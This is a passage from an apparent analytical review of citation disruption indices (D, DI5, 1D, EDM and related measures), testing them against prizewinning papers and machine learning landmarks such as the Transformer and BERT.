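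Their comparison of abstracts is more useful. Among papers with positive scores, those with higher scores were more similar to their top reference, as expected if both were answering the same question. The effect was small after controlling for shared field, publication dates and citation counts. When D rose by ten percentile points, similarity rose by about half a point.

Funk and Owen-Smith looked for displacement more directly in an early working paper on patents, *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* (2012). They compared the predecessors of disruptive patents with similar control patents. On average, the predecessors received 0.04 fewer citations than the controls before the disruptive patents appeared, and 0.33 fewer afterwards.

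This is partly a result of how the score is defined, because a patent scores high only if few later patents cite its predecessors. Data on what researchers do, such as Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' counts of model architectures from abstracts, would be better evidence.

Larrègue and Gingras are therefore right that D hasn't been shown to measure innovation, and they are right to distrust comparisons between groups with different citing habits. Averaging over millions of papers reduces random noise but doesn't remove systematic differences. Their case is weaker against using D more modestly, to find well-cited papers within one field and period that authors now cite instead of an earlier paper.

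### Important papers with low scores

A negative score means that later authors usually cite a paper together with its sources. They cite some of the most important work in science this way. The sodium experiment scored −0.55, yet Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for it. The 2001 paper on the draft human genome was a milestone in genetics, but it scored −0.017, in the bottom 6% of papers. It built on the discovery of DNA's structure and gave nobody a reason to stop citing earlier work.

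A consolidating paper can therefore be a major one. A strongly negative score suggests that a paper is important, because the size of D depends on how the paper's citations compare with those of its top reference. To reach either −0.5 or 0.5, a paper must attract a lot of citations relative to its sources. Lin, Yang and Wu found that Nobel-winning papers were three to six times as common among strongly consolidating papers as among papers overall.

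Scores near zero are harder to interpret. A paper may score near zero because few people cite it, because its disruptive and consolidating citations cancel out, or because it made a major contribution but cites something far more famous.

Leibel and colleagues tested whether the papers researchers consider groundbreaking score higher than their other work. They used a survey in which 459 researchers at Norwegian institutions assessed 1,214 of their own papers from 2015 to 2018 and called 27% of them groundbreaking. Among papers by the same author, the groundbreaking ones had slightly lower D scores than the rest, and DI5 scores did not reliably differ.

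The survey left "groundbreaking" undefined, and authors may misjudge their own papers. The five-year citation window may also have been too short to capture some papers' influence. But Leibel and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that most breakthroughs don't displace anything. They cite an analysis by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken of 335 articles behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. In 77%, the researchers answered a known question in a way that agreed with existing theory, and only 11% challenged earlier literature.

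The same could happen in machine learning. If researchers made an established model far more capable by training it on much more data, later authors might well cite their paper alongside the one that introduced the model. The new paper would then score below zero, no matter how much more capable the model became.

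## Do revised indices identify recognised breakthroughs better?

Many important papers score near or below zero on D, so several teams have revised it. They usually test a revised index by checking whether prizewinning papers score higher on it than ordinary papers. Some revised indices do far better than D on this test. But prizewinning papers tend to be heavily cited, so an index can pass the test by measuring fame instead of disruption.

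### Changing the counts

The simplest revision drops n_k from the formula, which leaves B. Papers that cite a famous reference but not the focal paper no longer pull the score towards zero, although long reference lists can still lower it.

DI5 instead changes n_j by requiring at least five shared references. Many authors cite one or two very well-known papers regardless of topic, and D treats any such overlap as consolidation. Leibel and colleagues explain that the higher threshold should make the score depend less on which sources the focal paper cites and more on how later researchers use them.

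DI5 counts a citing paper against the original only if it cites at least five of the original's references, and this can change the sign of a score. Suppose a paper has 30 references and 100 citations. Of the citing papers, 20 cite none of its references, 70 cite between one and four, and 10 cite five or more. Another 970 papers cite the references but not the paper. D is (20 − 80) / 1,070, or −0.056. DI5 leaves out the 70 papers with a small overlap, so it is (20 − 10) / 1,000, or 0.01. Because of the threshold, a paper with only four references can never have a DI5 below zero.

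### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie designed 1D, the one-reference disruption index, to deal with long reference lists. It compares the focal paper with each of its references separately. For a reference r, let n_i(r) be the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, n_j(r) the number that cite both, and n_k(r) the number that cite r but not the focal paper. If T(r) is the total of these three counts, the score against that reference is

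d(r) = (n_i(r) − n_j(r)) / T(r)

and 1D is the average over all m references:

1D = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(m)] / m

A longer list adds terms to the average but doesn't change the counts inside the existing terms. Deng and colleagues had already published the same average in 2025 under the name "reference disruption", paired with a second score for how far later papers displace the focal paper. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) gives the formula for reference disruption.

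The invented sequence model cites only one older model, so its 1D equals its D, 0.05. Suppose it also cited three obscure papers, each with ten later citations, five from papers that also cite the new model and five from papers that don't. If all those later papers cite the older model too, D stays at 0.05, because none of them moves to a different group. But each obscure reference scores (95 − 5) / 105, or 0.86, which raises 1D to 0.66.

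Huang and Xie also define a version that weights each reference by its number of citations, which would give the sequence model about 0.12. They used the unweighted version in their tests.

### EDM and simultaneous discoveries

The Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM) replaces the counts altogether. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) developed it in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, partly because D can give opposite scores to two papers that report the same discovery.

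Their clearest example is the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published it in 1964, and Peter Higgs published it independently a few weeks later. The work led to the 2013 Nobel Prize in physics. Englert and Brout's paper has a D of 0.15, which puts it in the top 2.8% of papers, while Higgs's has a D of −0.27, which puts it in the bottom 0.1%.

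A single citation can cause a split like this. Suppose the second team hears of the first team's paper and cites it just before publication. Later papers usually cite both, and each one that does counts towards the second paper's n_j, because the second paper cites the first. The first paper doesn't cite the second, so the same later papers can count towards its n_i. If each team cites the other, both scores fall. The two 1970 papers that reported reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, both rank at the very bottom by D.

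EDM uses a technique that computer scientists first developed for words. The technique represents each item by a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. In EDM, each paper has a past vector for what it builds on and a future vector for what it leads to.

A program learns these vectors from random walks through the citation network. Some walks go forward in time, from a paper to one that cites it, then to one that cites that paper, and so on. For these walks, the program adjusts the starting paper's future vector until it predicts the past vectors of the papers along the way. Other walks go backward through reference lists, and for these the program adjusts the starting paper's past vector until it predicts the future vectors of the earlier papers.

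After training, a paper's future vector points roughly in the average direction of its descendants' past vectors. If the descendants build on the same work as the paper did, its own two vectors point in similar directions. If they build on something else, the vectors diverge. EDM measures the gap:

EDM = 1 − cos(future vector, past vector)

The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A citation between rival discoverers has little effect on it because the walks follow many other links too. Higgs's paper and Englert and Brout's paper both score 0.96.

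Two papers that make the same discovery should also have similar future vectors, so EDM can be used to search for such pairs. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, by the same three researchers, reports 18,417 candidate pairs in the Web of Science. They checked 80 highly cited pairs by hand and judged 64 to be real simultaneous discoveries.

A higher EDM was also associated with greater odds of being a Nobel paper (odds ratio 1.34) and of being a milestone paper chosen by the American Physical Society (odds ratio 1.23), while D had no statistically significant relationship with either outcome.

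Of the 57 milestone papers in the bottom tenth by D, 25 had low scores because rival discoverers had cited each other or because one team had split its work across several papers. With those 25 removed, most of the cluster of low-scoring milestones disappeared. This is good evidence that D misjudges some important papers, but the comparison is one-sided, because a citation between rivals can also raise the score of whichever paper came first. A fair correction would also remove high-scoring papers that benefited this way.

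EDM probably also raises some scores that D gets right. Kim and colleagues list the 11 papers on which EDM and D disagree most and describe all of them as simultaneous discoveries. One is Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, the standard example of consolidating work. They pair it, as a simultaneous discovery, with a 1964 paper by Hohenberg and Kohn, which contains the theorems that Kohn and Sham used. Another is Steven Weinberg's 1967 model of leptons, which they pair with a paper published six years earlier. EDM puts both Kohn and Sham's paper and Weinberg's in the top 5%. An index that ranks Kohn and Sham's paper so high may be good at finding important physics, but it no longer distinguishes disruptive work from consolidating work.

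EDM has no natural dividing line between disruptive and consolidating papers either. Its scale depends on the training settings, so Kim and colleagues recommend comparing ranks rather than raw scores.

### Six sets of celebrated papers

Huang and Xie ran the broadest test of 1D. They collected six sets of papers that experts had singled out and compared them with about 41 million others. The table shows the AUC for D and 1D on each set. The last column shows how well ranking papers by the length of their reference lists alone, longest first, identifies the papers experts chose.

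| Set | Papers | D | 1D | List length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

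1D does well on every set, with AUCs from 0.94 to 0.98, while D ranges from 0.26 to 0.79. List length alone can't explain the results for 1D, because prizewinners have unusually short lists in some sets and unusually long ones in others.

The two computer science sets are the most relevant to AI, and D gives very different results on them. It does best on papers linked to the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. But only 38 of the 79 Turing papers had usable data, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC is wide, from roughly 0.71 to 0.88. The Turing papers also have short reference lists, which tend to raise D. Ranking papers by list length alone, shortest first, would give an AUC of 0.69, so much of D's success here could come from list length.

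Test of Time awards go to older conference papers that have proved influential. Their reference lists are of ordinary length, and D's AUC on this set is 0.55, barely better than guessing. This set is larger and closer to everyday computing research, so it is probably the better guide. It covers 12 conference series, including three in computer vision, but none of the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR).

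An index with an AUC far below 0.5 still contains information. Reversing the ranking would turn D's 0.26 on the *Science* breakthroughs into 0.74. Few of those breakthroughs challenged earlier work, so an index of displacement could reasonably rank them low. Long reference lists would also lower their scores. The benchmark counts low scores as errors whichever of these explains them.

### Why celebrated papers rarely score below zero on 1D

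Lin and colleagues replied that 1D gets its high AUCs by scoring nearly all important work as disruptive. Their main example is the sodium paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, which scores −0.55 on D and +0.61 on 1D. The 1D score is an average over the paper's 12 references in OpenAlex, and high scores against little-cited papers on trapping atoms outweigh the negative score against the rubidium paper. A parallel experiment with lithium gives a score of about zero (−0.04).

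Of the 511 Nobel papers in the sample, 107 also have a negative D, and 106 of those have a positive 1D.

They trace this to an inequality. Let N be the number of citations to the focal paper. The score against a reference r can then be written as

d(r) = (N − 2n_j(r)) / (N + n_k(r))

For this to be negative, more than half of the papers that cite the focal paper must also cite r. That is impossible unless r has more than N/2 citations in total. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper therefore always gives a positive score, no matter how authors use it. More generally, if C(r) is the number of later citations to r,

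d(r) ≥ 1 − 2C(r)/N

For example, a paper might have 1,000 citations and one of its references 100. Even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper, the most consolidating case possible, the score is (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.8.

Citations fall off steeply after the first few references on a list, so a famous paper has many references like this one. Suppose its most-cited reference has five times as many citations as the paper. On the curve that Lin, Li and Wu fitted to real reference lists, every reference from the seventh onwards would have to give a positive score, which is 23 references in a list of 29. For a typical paper, whose most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper, only references from the 36th onwards would have to give a positive score. The inequality therefore protects famous papers from negative scores far more than it protects ordinary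 ones.

A higher citation count also raises 1D more directly. Suppose two papers cite the same reference, which has 500 citations, and a fifth of each paper's citations come from work that also cites the reference. The first paper has 20 citations and scores 0.02 against the reference. The second scores 0.46 only because it has 1,000 citations.

D also depends on citation counts, since more citations raise a disruptive paper's score and lower a consolidating paper's. That is why ignoring the sign of D raises its AUC on Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring the sign removes the information about which papers were disruptive, yet it closes more than half of the gap to 1D, which scores 0.97 in the same test.

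The sodium paper is a less clear-cut example than Lin and colleagues suggest. Kim and colleagues would probably see its low D as another result of near-simultaneous discovery, since it followed the rubidium paper so closely. The sodium paper also displaced older methods of trapping atoms, if citations are a fair guide. Its 1D of 0.61 correctly summarises how it compares with its average reference, but is a poor summary of how it compares with the work it most resembles.

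The weighted version of 1D might offer a compromise. For the four references whose scores Lin and colleagues give in the text, the simple average is about 0.3 and the citation-weighted average is about −0.3, so weighting seems to restore the negative sign here. But it would also bring back D's dependence on a few famous references, and neither side reports how the weighted version performs on prizewinning papers.

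### Does 1D settle the argument about team size?

On 1D, large teams look more disruptive than small ones. Huang and Xie found that the average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and that the pattern holds in each of four broad areas of science and with every citation window they tried. A positive 1D means very little by itself, because the average solo-authored paper already scores well above zero.

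Lin and colleagues object that 1D rises with the length of the reference list, since longer lists include more of the little-cited references that produce high scores. Large teams write longer lists, so they would score higher even if their work were no more disruptive. Huang and Xie acknowledge that average 1D increases over much of the range of list lengths, but say this might reflect real differences between papers with long and short lists. Zhou and colleagues found that 1D is more strongly correlated with list length than D is, in the opposite direction, so 1D appears to introduce a new bias while removing an existing one.

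Lin and colleagues then compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Within each group, papers by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5% of D scores. This is a fairer comparison, but it covers only the consolidating end of the scale. Large teams' papers tend to attract more citations, which makes both strongly positive and strongly negative scores more likely. To show that large teams favour consolidation, they would also need to report how often those teams' papers are in the top 5%.

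Switching to 1D therefore mainly shows how easily the choice of index can determine the result. It doesn't overturn the small negative effect that Leibel and Bornmann found in most of their models.

### Citation counts do better

If 1D ranks prizewinners highly because they are famous, a simpler measure of fame should do at least as well. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. They compared the total number of citations with eight indices: D, B, DI5, 1D and four others. One of the four, called ND, divides n_k by the number of references and never goes below zero:

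ND = n_i / (n_i + n_j + n_k / m)

Another index combines B with the five-reference threshold of DI5. The remaining two are versions of D, one that leaves out self-citations and one that counts individual citations instead of papers. The table shows the AUCs for the main indices.

| Set | Papers | D | B | DI5 | ND | 1D | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 35 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
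| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Lasker Awards | 196 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| *Science* breakthroughs | 247 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Citation counts identified recognised breakthroughs better than every index on every set. In an earlier test, *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (Gebhart and Funk, 2023) similarly found that D ranked the average Nobel paper only slightly above the median paper, while citation counts ranked it in the top 10%. Funk is one of the two inventors of D.

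1D also scores much lower on the Turing papers here than in Huang and Xie's test (0.73 instead of 0.94), and slightly lower than DI5. The two tests used different databases and periods, and both had fewer than 40 Turing papers, so it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues propose two main criteria for a good index, and none of the eight indices meets both. An index should do better than guessing on every set of recognised papers, and adding it to the citation count should raise the AUC by at least 1%. DI5, ND and 1D meet only the first criterion. The other five, including D and B, fail the first and meet the second only on the Turing papers.

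The second criterion is almost impossible to meet on some of these sets. The citation count has an AUC of 0.9986 for Nobel papers, so even a perfect index could add only 0.0014, well short of the 1% required. For Turing papers, where there is more room for improvement, adding D raises the AUC by 0.025 and adding B raises it by 0.034. Combining B with the threshold of DI5 gives the largest gain, 0.063, while adding 1D gives none.

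These gains, which come from computer science, are the best evidence in the prize data that an index can add information beyond citation counts. But they are uncertain. With 35 papers, the margin of error on a single AUC is about 0.08 either way, although comparing AUCs on the same papers is somewhat more precise. Zhou and colleagues also add the index to the citation count with an adjustable weight. A weight of zero leaves the citation count unchanged, so choosing the best weight can raise the AUC by chance but can't lower it. Testing the chosen weight on new papers would remove this advantage.

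They also checked whether scores drift as citations accumulate. For nearly six million papers, they compared each index at five and ten years. With no drift, a randomly chosen paper would have a 50% chance of a higher score at ten years. That chance was above 60% for D, B and the other three indices that failed the first criterion, while DI5, ND and 1D showed no clear trend.

An upward drift makes it unfair to compare a five-year score with a ten-year one, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the index. Displacement depends on what later researchers do, and they may take years to abandon an older method. Zhou and colleagues instead assume that a paper's disruptiveness is fixed on the day it appears. The test also counts only the direction of a change, so an index whose scores swing widely would pass if as many rose as fell.

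Another problem with 1D and ND is that, unlike D, they score review articles higher on average than original research. One would expect this from indices that respond strongly to citations, since reviews are often heavily cited.

### Disruption or fame?

The prize tests mostly measure fame. Citation counts pass them almost perfectly, even though a citation count contains no information about whether a paper displaced anything. Huang and Xie accept that recognition can reflect influence, importance or award conventions as well as disruption. So although 1D's high AUCs are good evidence that it finds celebrated papers, they are weak evidence that it finds disruptive ones.

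D's low AUCs are equally weak evidence that it measures displacement poorly. They do show that D is unsuitable as a general detector of important papers, especially in computer science, where it barely separated the Test of Time winners from other work.

Zhou and colleagues used prizes in their tests but share these doubts about them. They compare the tests to expecting a fitness index for schoolchildren to pick out future world champions. They would prefer a larger collection of papers that are clearly disruptive but not of Nobel standard, chosen by human readers, text analysis or a panel of language models. Such a collection would be most useful if it also contained consolidating papers with similar numbers of citations, so that an index could not separate the two groups by fame.

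The survey described earlier is closer to this design, because its 20 scholars were asked for both disruptive and consolidating papers. Scoring the same nominations with 1D and EDM would be a simple way to test whether these indices can still recognise consolidating work. The inequality suggests that 1D would do poorly on the most famous nominees.

The Norwegian survey also doesn't rely on prizes, and its results don't support the simpler revisions. Leibel and colleagues tried versions of D and DI5 without n_k, as well as weighted versions, and none matched researchers' views of their own groundbreaking papers better than the originals did. When they kept only papers with at least ten citations and nearly complete reference data, D and DI5 both did worse. But groundbreaking papers need not be disruptive, so this test has some of the same ambiguity as one based on prizes.

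In *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) describe a larger survey that they plan to run. They will ask more than 18,000 immunologists to name a revolutionary discovery in their field and the papers behind it, and they expect about 2.8%, or roughly 500 people, to reply. They will illustrate what they mean by a revolution with the discovery of isotopes and atomic numbers in chemistry, which avoids hinting at an answer in immunology. They will then check whether the nominated papers have higher D and DI5 scores than other immunology papers, controlling for the number of citations and references, which should make it harder for fame alone to produce a good result. The plan doesn't include 1D or EDM.

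## Do the indices single out the papers that changed machine learning?

So far, the indices don't do this reliably. Published scores for landmark machine learning papers range from strongly disruptive to slightly consolidating, and the highest score is probably due in large part to missing references. In tests on award-winning computing papers, D did fairly well on Turing Award papers but barely better than chance on Test of Time winners. Citation data in machine learning are also hard to interpret because researchers publish the same work in several places, replace methods within a few years and cite a handful of shared tools in nearly every paper.

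### Scores of landmark papers

| Paper | What it introduced | Score | Database and window | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blei and colleagues (2003) | Latent Dirichlet allocation, a way of finding topics in text | 0.42 | OpenAlex, no fixed window | Li and colleagues |
| Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) | Attention, for machine translation | 0.10 | OpenAlex, five years | Ustyuzhanin and colleagues |
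| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | The Transformer | 0.46 | OpenAlex, no fixed window | Li and colleagues |
| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | The Transformer | None possible | OpenAlex, five years | Ustyuzhanin and colleagues |
| Devlin and colleagues (2018) | BERT, a Transformer trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to particular tasks | −0.06 | OpenAlex, five years | Ustyuzhanin and colleagues |

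The Transformer paper's score of 0.46 would put it well inside the top 1% of all papers, and Li and colleagues treat the Transformer as having displaced the LSTM. They also report an average score of 0.58 for the ten disruptive papers that the 2019 panel of scholars named most often. Those ten include the Transformer paper and the papers by Watson and Crick and by Turing.

A score of 0.46 is surprisingly high for a paper like this, and the approximation D ≈ B / (1 + b) shows what it would take. In their table, Li and colleagues credit the LSTM paper with 80,575 citations and the Transformer paper with 56,144, but in their text they give the same two numbers the other way round. With the table's figures, b is 1.44 and B would have to be 1.12, which is above its maximum of 1. With the text's figures, b is 0.70 and B is 0.78, so 89% of the papers citing the Transformer would cite nothing on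 its reference list. (The table's figures aren't strictly impossible, because citations to the LSTM from before 2017 don't enter n_k.)

That would be remarkable if the reference list were complete, because the Transformer paper cites the work that introduced dropout, residual connections and the Adam optimiser, all of which turn up constantly in later machine learning papers. But the record probably lacks many of these references. Li and colleagues describe their data as journal articles and note that the Transformer paper mainly cites conference papers. A diagram in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* also marks some of the Transformer paper's references as absent from OpenAlex. A missing reference can move later papers from n_j to n_i and take others out of n_k, and both changes raise the score. Counts of model architectures show that the Transformer did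 displace the LSTM, but a D of 0.46 adds little to that evidence.

The scores from Ustyuzhanin and colleagues are much smaller, and it isn't clear which index they belong to. Their paper presents them as evidence about disruption indices in general, but the chart's caption refers to the variant without n_k, which is B. If they are values of B, 55% of the papers citing Bahdanau's paper cite none of its references, as do 47% of those citing BERT. D would then be even closer to zero. For example, if ten times as many papers cited only the references as cited Bahdanau's paper, a B of 0.10 would become a D of 0.009.

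BERT's negative score is a reasonable description of how people cite it. BERT is a Transformer, so authors who discuss it have good reason to cite the Transformer paper too. BERT was still one of the most influential language models of its time.

Neither group scores AlexNet, the 2012 network that started computer vision's switch to deep learning, or ResNet, the 2015 design that made much deeper networks practical to train. Any serious test of these indices should include both. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that the share of computer vision preprints using hand-designed image features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share using deep convolutional networks like AlexNet rose from zero to about 79%.

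Both papers could be expected to score low anyway. AlexNet's reference list includes the paper on ImageNet, the set of labelled images used to train it, and vision researchers kept citing ImageNet for years. ResNet's list includes AlexNet and VGG, a 2014 network that came between them. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* uses these three networks as its example of a line of research in which later milestones keep citing earlier ones. A vision paper that cites all three in its introduction counts towards n_j for ResNet, even if its authors would never use AlexNet.

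### One paper, several records

Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint, present the paper at a conference some months later and sometimes publish a journal version. A database may store these versions as one work or as several. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues matched 97.4% of their citation records to OpenAlex, using a title search as a fallback, but still found no clean record for the Transformer paper.

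Splitting a paper's own record pushes its score towards zero. In the invented example, 60 later papers cite only the sequence model, 40 cite both it and the older model, and 300 cite only the older one. Suppose a database splits the sequence model's citations evenly between a preprint record and a conference record. The preprint record keeps 30 of the 60 papers and 20 of the 40. The other 20 papers that cite both models now appear to cite only the older one, so they count towards n_k. The preprint's D is (30 − 20) / (50 + 320), or 0.027, about half the correct value of 0.05.

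Splitting the older model's record has a larger effect in the opposite direction. If half of the citations to the older model go to a record that isn't on the new paper's reference list, 20 of the 40 papers that cited both models appear to cite only the new one, and 150 of the 300 that cited only the older model drop out of the calculation. D becomes (80 − 20) / 250, or 0.24, which is nearly five times the correct value, although no citations have changed. Anyone who finds a surprising score in machine learning should therefore count the records for the paper and its main predecessors before looking for an explanation in the research.

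Versions can also differ in what they cite. Li and colleagues examined 2,461 pairs of linked versions in OpenAlex, such as a conference paper and the journal article that grew out of it. In one pair, from materials science, the conference version had 11 references and the journal version had 47. In 97.7% of the pairs, no later paper cited both versions. Li and colleagues take this to mean that researchers treat the versions as separate contributions. It could equally mean that researchers see no need to cite both, in which case each version's score describes only part of the work's influence.

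*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* reports that 60.3% of 191 million articles and preprints in OpenAlex have no references in their records. Adding OpenAlex's citation links to Semantic Scholar, another open database, only reduced the share of records without references there from 59.1% to 56.1%. However, about 90% of the OpenAlex papers with at least five citations in their first five years have a reference list. Web of Science has more complete lists, but its coverage is strongest for journals, and the best-known machine learning papers mostly appeared at conferences.

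### Fast turnover

The choice of citation window matters more when new methods quickly replace old ones. When a new model comes out, its first users have to show that it beats the old one, so they run both and cite both. Once the new model is standard, users can cite it alone.

In the invented case, 10 papers from the first two years cite only the new model, 25 cite both and 150 cite only the older one. D is then (10 − 25) / 185, or −0.08. By the end of the full period the counts are 60, 40 and 300, and D is 0.05. The new model scores as consolidating while researchers are switching to it, and as disruptive only after most of them have switched. If another model later replaces this one, the score could change again, because authors who review the history of a method often cite the whole line of models together.

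### Optimisers and other shared tools

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Most machine learning papers use one of a few standard optimisers and cite the paper that introduced it, as a chemist might cite the supplier of a reagent.

Suppose the invented paper adds a popular optimiser to its reference list. The optimiser has citations from 5,000 later papers that cite neither model, from 30 of the 60 that cited only the new model, and from 20 of the 40 that cited both models. Those 30 papers now share a reference with the new paper, so they move from n_i to n_j. The 5,000 join n_k. The counts become 30, 70 and 5,300, and

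D = (30 − 70) / 5,400 = −40 / 5,400 ≈ −0.007

The paper has gone from the top 5% of scores to the consolidating side of the scale, although nobody has changed their mind about either model. The 30 papers that moved changed the sign of D. The 5,000 only pull it towards zero, since without them D would be −40 / 400, or −0.10.

| Index | Without the optimiser | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | −0.007 |
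| B | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 1D | 0.05 | 0.025 |

1D works better here because it scores each reference separately. The new model still scores 0.05 against the older model, but it scores zero against the optimiser because 50 of the papers citing it also cite the optimiser and 50 don't. The average is 0.025, which is still positive, but each further tool cited in the same way would lower it. DI5 ignores overlaps of fewer than five references, which should help with one or two tools. But a later paper could easily share five references from a list of 40 through datasets, optimisers and training tricks alone.

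The optimiser is also a problem for the idea that D measures how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference. Here that reference is the optimiser, with at least 5,050 citations against the older model's 340, but the new model never competed with it. For a machine learning paper, an analyst would need to pick out the references that are real alternatives to the new method, which takes some knowledge of the field.

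*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* offers one way to separate tools from rivals, using the Transformer paper's reference list as an example. Most of the other works on the list cite the LSTM paper and Bahdanau's attention paper, so the researchers call both papers foundations. A 2017 study of design choices in neural translation cites the most other works on the list, which makes it an extension of them. The Transformer's designers used dropout and layer normalisation, two techniques that help networks train, as ready-made parts, and the papers on these techniques have few links to the rest of the list.

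The same reasoning leads to three indices for scoring a paper by its later citations. For each paper that cites the focal paper, the first count is the number of the focal paper's references it also cites, and the second is the number of papers it cites that also cite the focal paper. The citation is foundational if the second count is larger and extensional if the first is larger. If both are zero, it is "generalizational", meaning the citing paper uses the focal paper as a tool or as background without engaging with the work around it. A tie above zero counts as half foundational and half extensional. The indices F, E and G are the foundational, extensional and generalizational shares of the focal paper's citations.

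When the Transformer is the focal paper, a biology paper that cites it and nothing related to it adds to G. A translation paper that cites it along with the LSTM and attention papers adds to E. A language-model paper might cite it along with two Transformer-based models (BERT and one other) and the Adam optimiser, which is among the Transformer's sources. That paper adds to F because it cites more works that build on the Transformer than sources of it, although D would count it as consolidating because it cites Adam.

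D combines different kinds of influence in n_i. In the data behind these indices, 74% of the citations that D counts as disruptive are generalizational. Across 23 million papers, D has a correlation of 0.37 with G but only 0.05 with F, because authors who use a tool seldom cite whatever it replaced, whether the tool was a great advance or a small one. Shared tools therefore distort D. For example, a popular optimiser can look disruptive while making the papers that cite it look consolidating.

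F doesn't measure displacement, however. It treats the LSTM paper as a foundation of the Transformer paper, which did the most to replace the LSTM. This is a fair description of the intellectual history, but it doesn't show which methods researchers abandoned. The categories also depend on who is citing. The researchers class Bahdanau's paper as a foundation for the Transformer, but they describe the attention mechanism as a "paradigmatic generalization" because biologists and others have adopted it as a component.

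### A test on 36,113 conference submissions

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, ran the largest test within machine learning, using 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2017 to 2025. ICLR makes its reviews and rejected papers public. Huang matched 77% of the submissions to Semantic Scholar and built a network of the citations among them.

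The study compares D with EDM, the index based on each paper's past and future vectors, and with two other measures. One is node2vec, an older method that turns a network into vectors but ignores the direction of citations. For the other, Huang asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to rate each paper's potential for disruption from 0 to 10, based on its title and abstract.

The main test is whether each measure gives high scores to 739 "recognised" papers. The second test uses 50 papers that another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled as disruptive or consolidating.

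| Measure | Submissions it could score | AUC for the recognised set | AUC for the language model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 62% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| D | 35% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| node2vec | 18% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini's rating | 100% | 0.42 | 0.75 |

EDM scores 0.83, rising to 0.86 for papers on language. The recognised set is the 2% of submissions with the most citations from other ICLR submissions, so the result shows that EDM is good at finding popular papers, but not whether those papers displaced anything. The tests on prizewinners have the same weakness, though less directly. Huang leaves citation counts out of the comparison because they would score a perfect 1 by definition.

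The AUCs of the two leading measures may come from different sets of papers. D needs at least one citation from within ICLR, and only 12,831 submissions have one. EDM also covers thousands of submissions that no other submission cites. These can't belong to the recognised set, where the minimum is 33 citations, so if EDM tends to rank them low, its AUC rises. Running both measures on the same papers would show how much of the gap remains.

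Counting only citations within ICLR severely limits D. The Transformer, ResNet and BERT all appeared at other conferences, so they are missing from every reference list in the network. Bahdanau's attention paper and the Adam optimiser did appear at ICLR, but in 2015, before the data begin. A submission that built entirely on such work has no recorded references, so it scores 1 as soon as another submission cites it. This probably partly explains why D scores in the study bunch near 0 and near 1, which Huang attributes to the sparsity of the network.

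The restriction also leaves out most of the citations to a successful paper. For another part of the study, Huang collected citations from a much wider range of papers and found that 7,332 submissions received 792,018 citations within three years, an average of 108 each. Inside the ICLR network, 33 citations were enough to put a paper in the top 2%. A fairer test of D would use the wider set of citations and complete reference lists.

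The language model's labels come closer to the concept of disruption, and EDM did no better than guessing at predicting them. But the labels are too few and too inconsistent to settle much. Claude labelled the 50 papers twice, and Huang counted a paper as disruptive if it got that label in either run. That gave nine disruptive papers, only two of which had the label in both runs. With so few, the margin of error on each AUC is about 0.2 either way. GPT-4o-mini's lead mostly shows that two language models given similar definitions and the same abstracts tend to agree. D had an unfair advantage because the labelling prompt included each paper's D score, with an instruction not to copy it, but its AUC was still only 0.57.

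### Award winners and unstable ranks

Huang also looked up 27 winners of ICLR's Outstanding Paper awards from 2021 to 2025. D was available for 14 of them and EDM for 24. Only one of the eight winners from the last two years had a D score, because the rest had too few citations from later submissions.

EDM ranks several of the winners low. It puts a 2021 paper that gave a general mathematical treatment of diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, at the 26th percentile. It puts a 2022 refinement of diffusion models at the 8th, a 2024 paper on how such models generalise at the 2nd, and a paper on simulating physical systems at the 17th. Huang calls this a blind spot for follow-up work and recommends combining EDM with a language model's rating.

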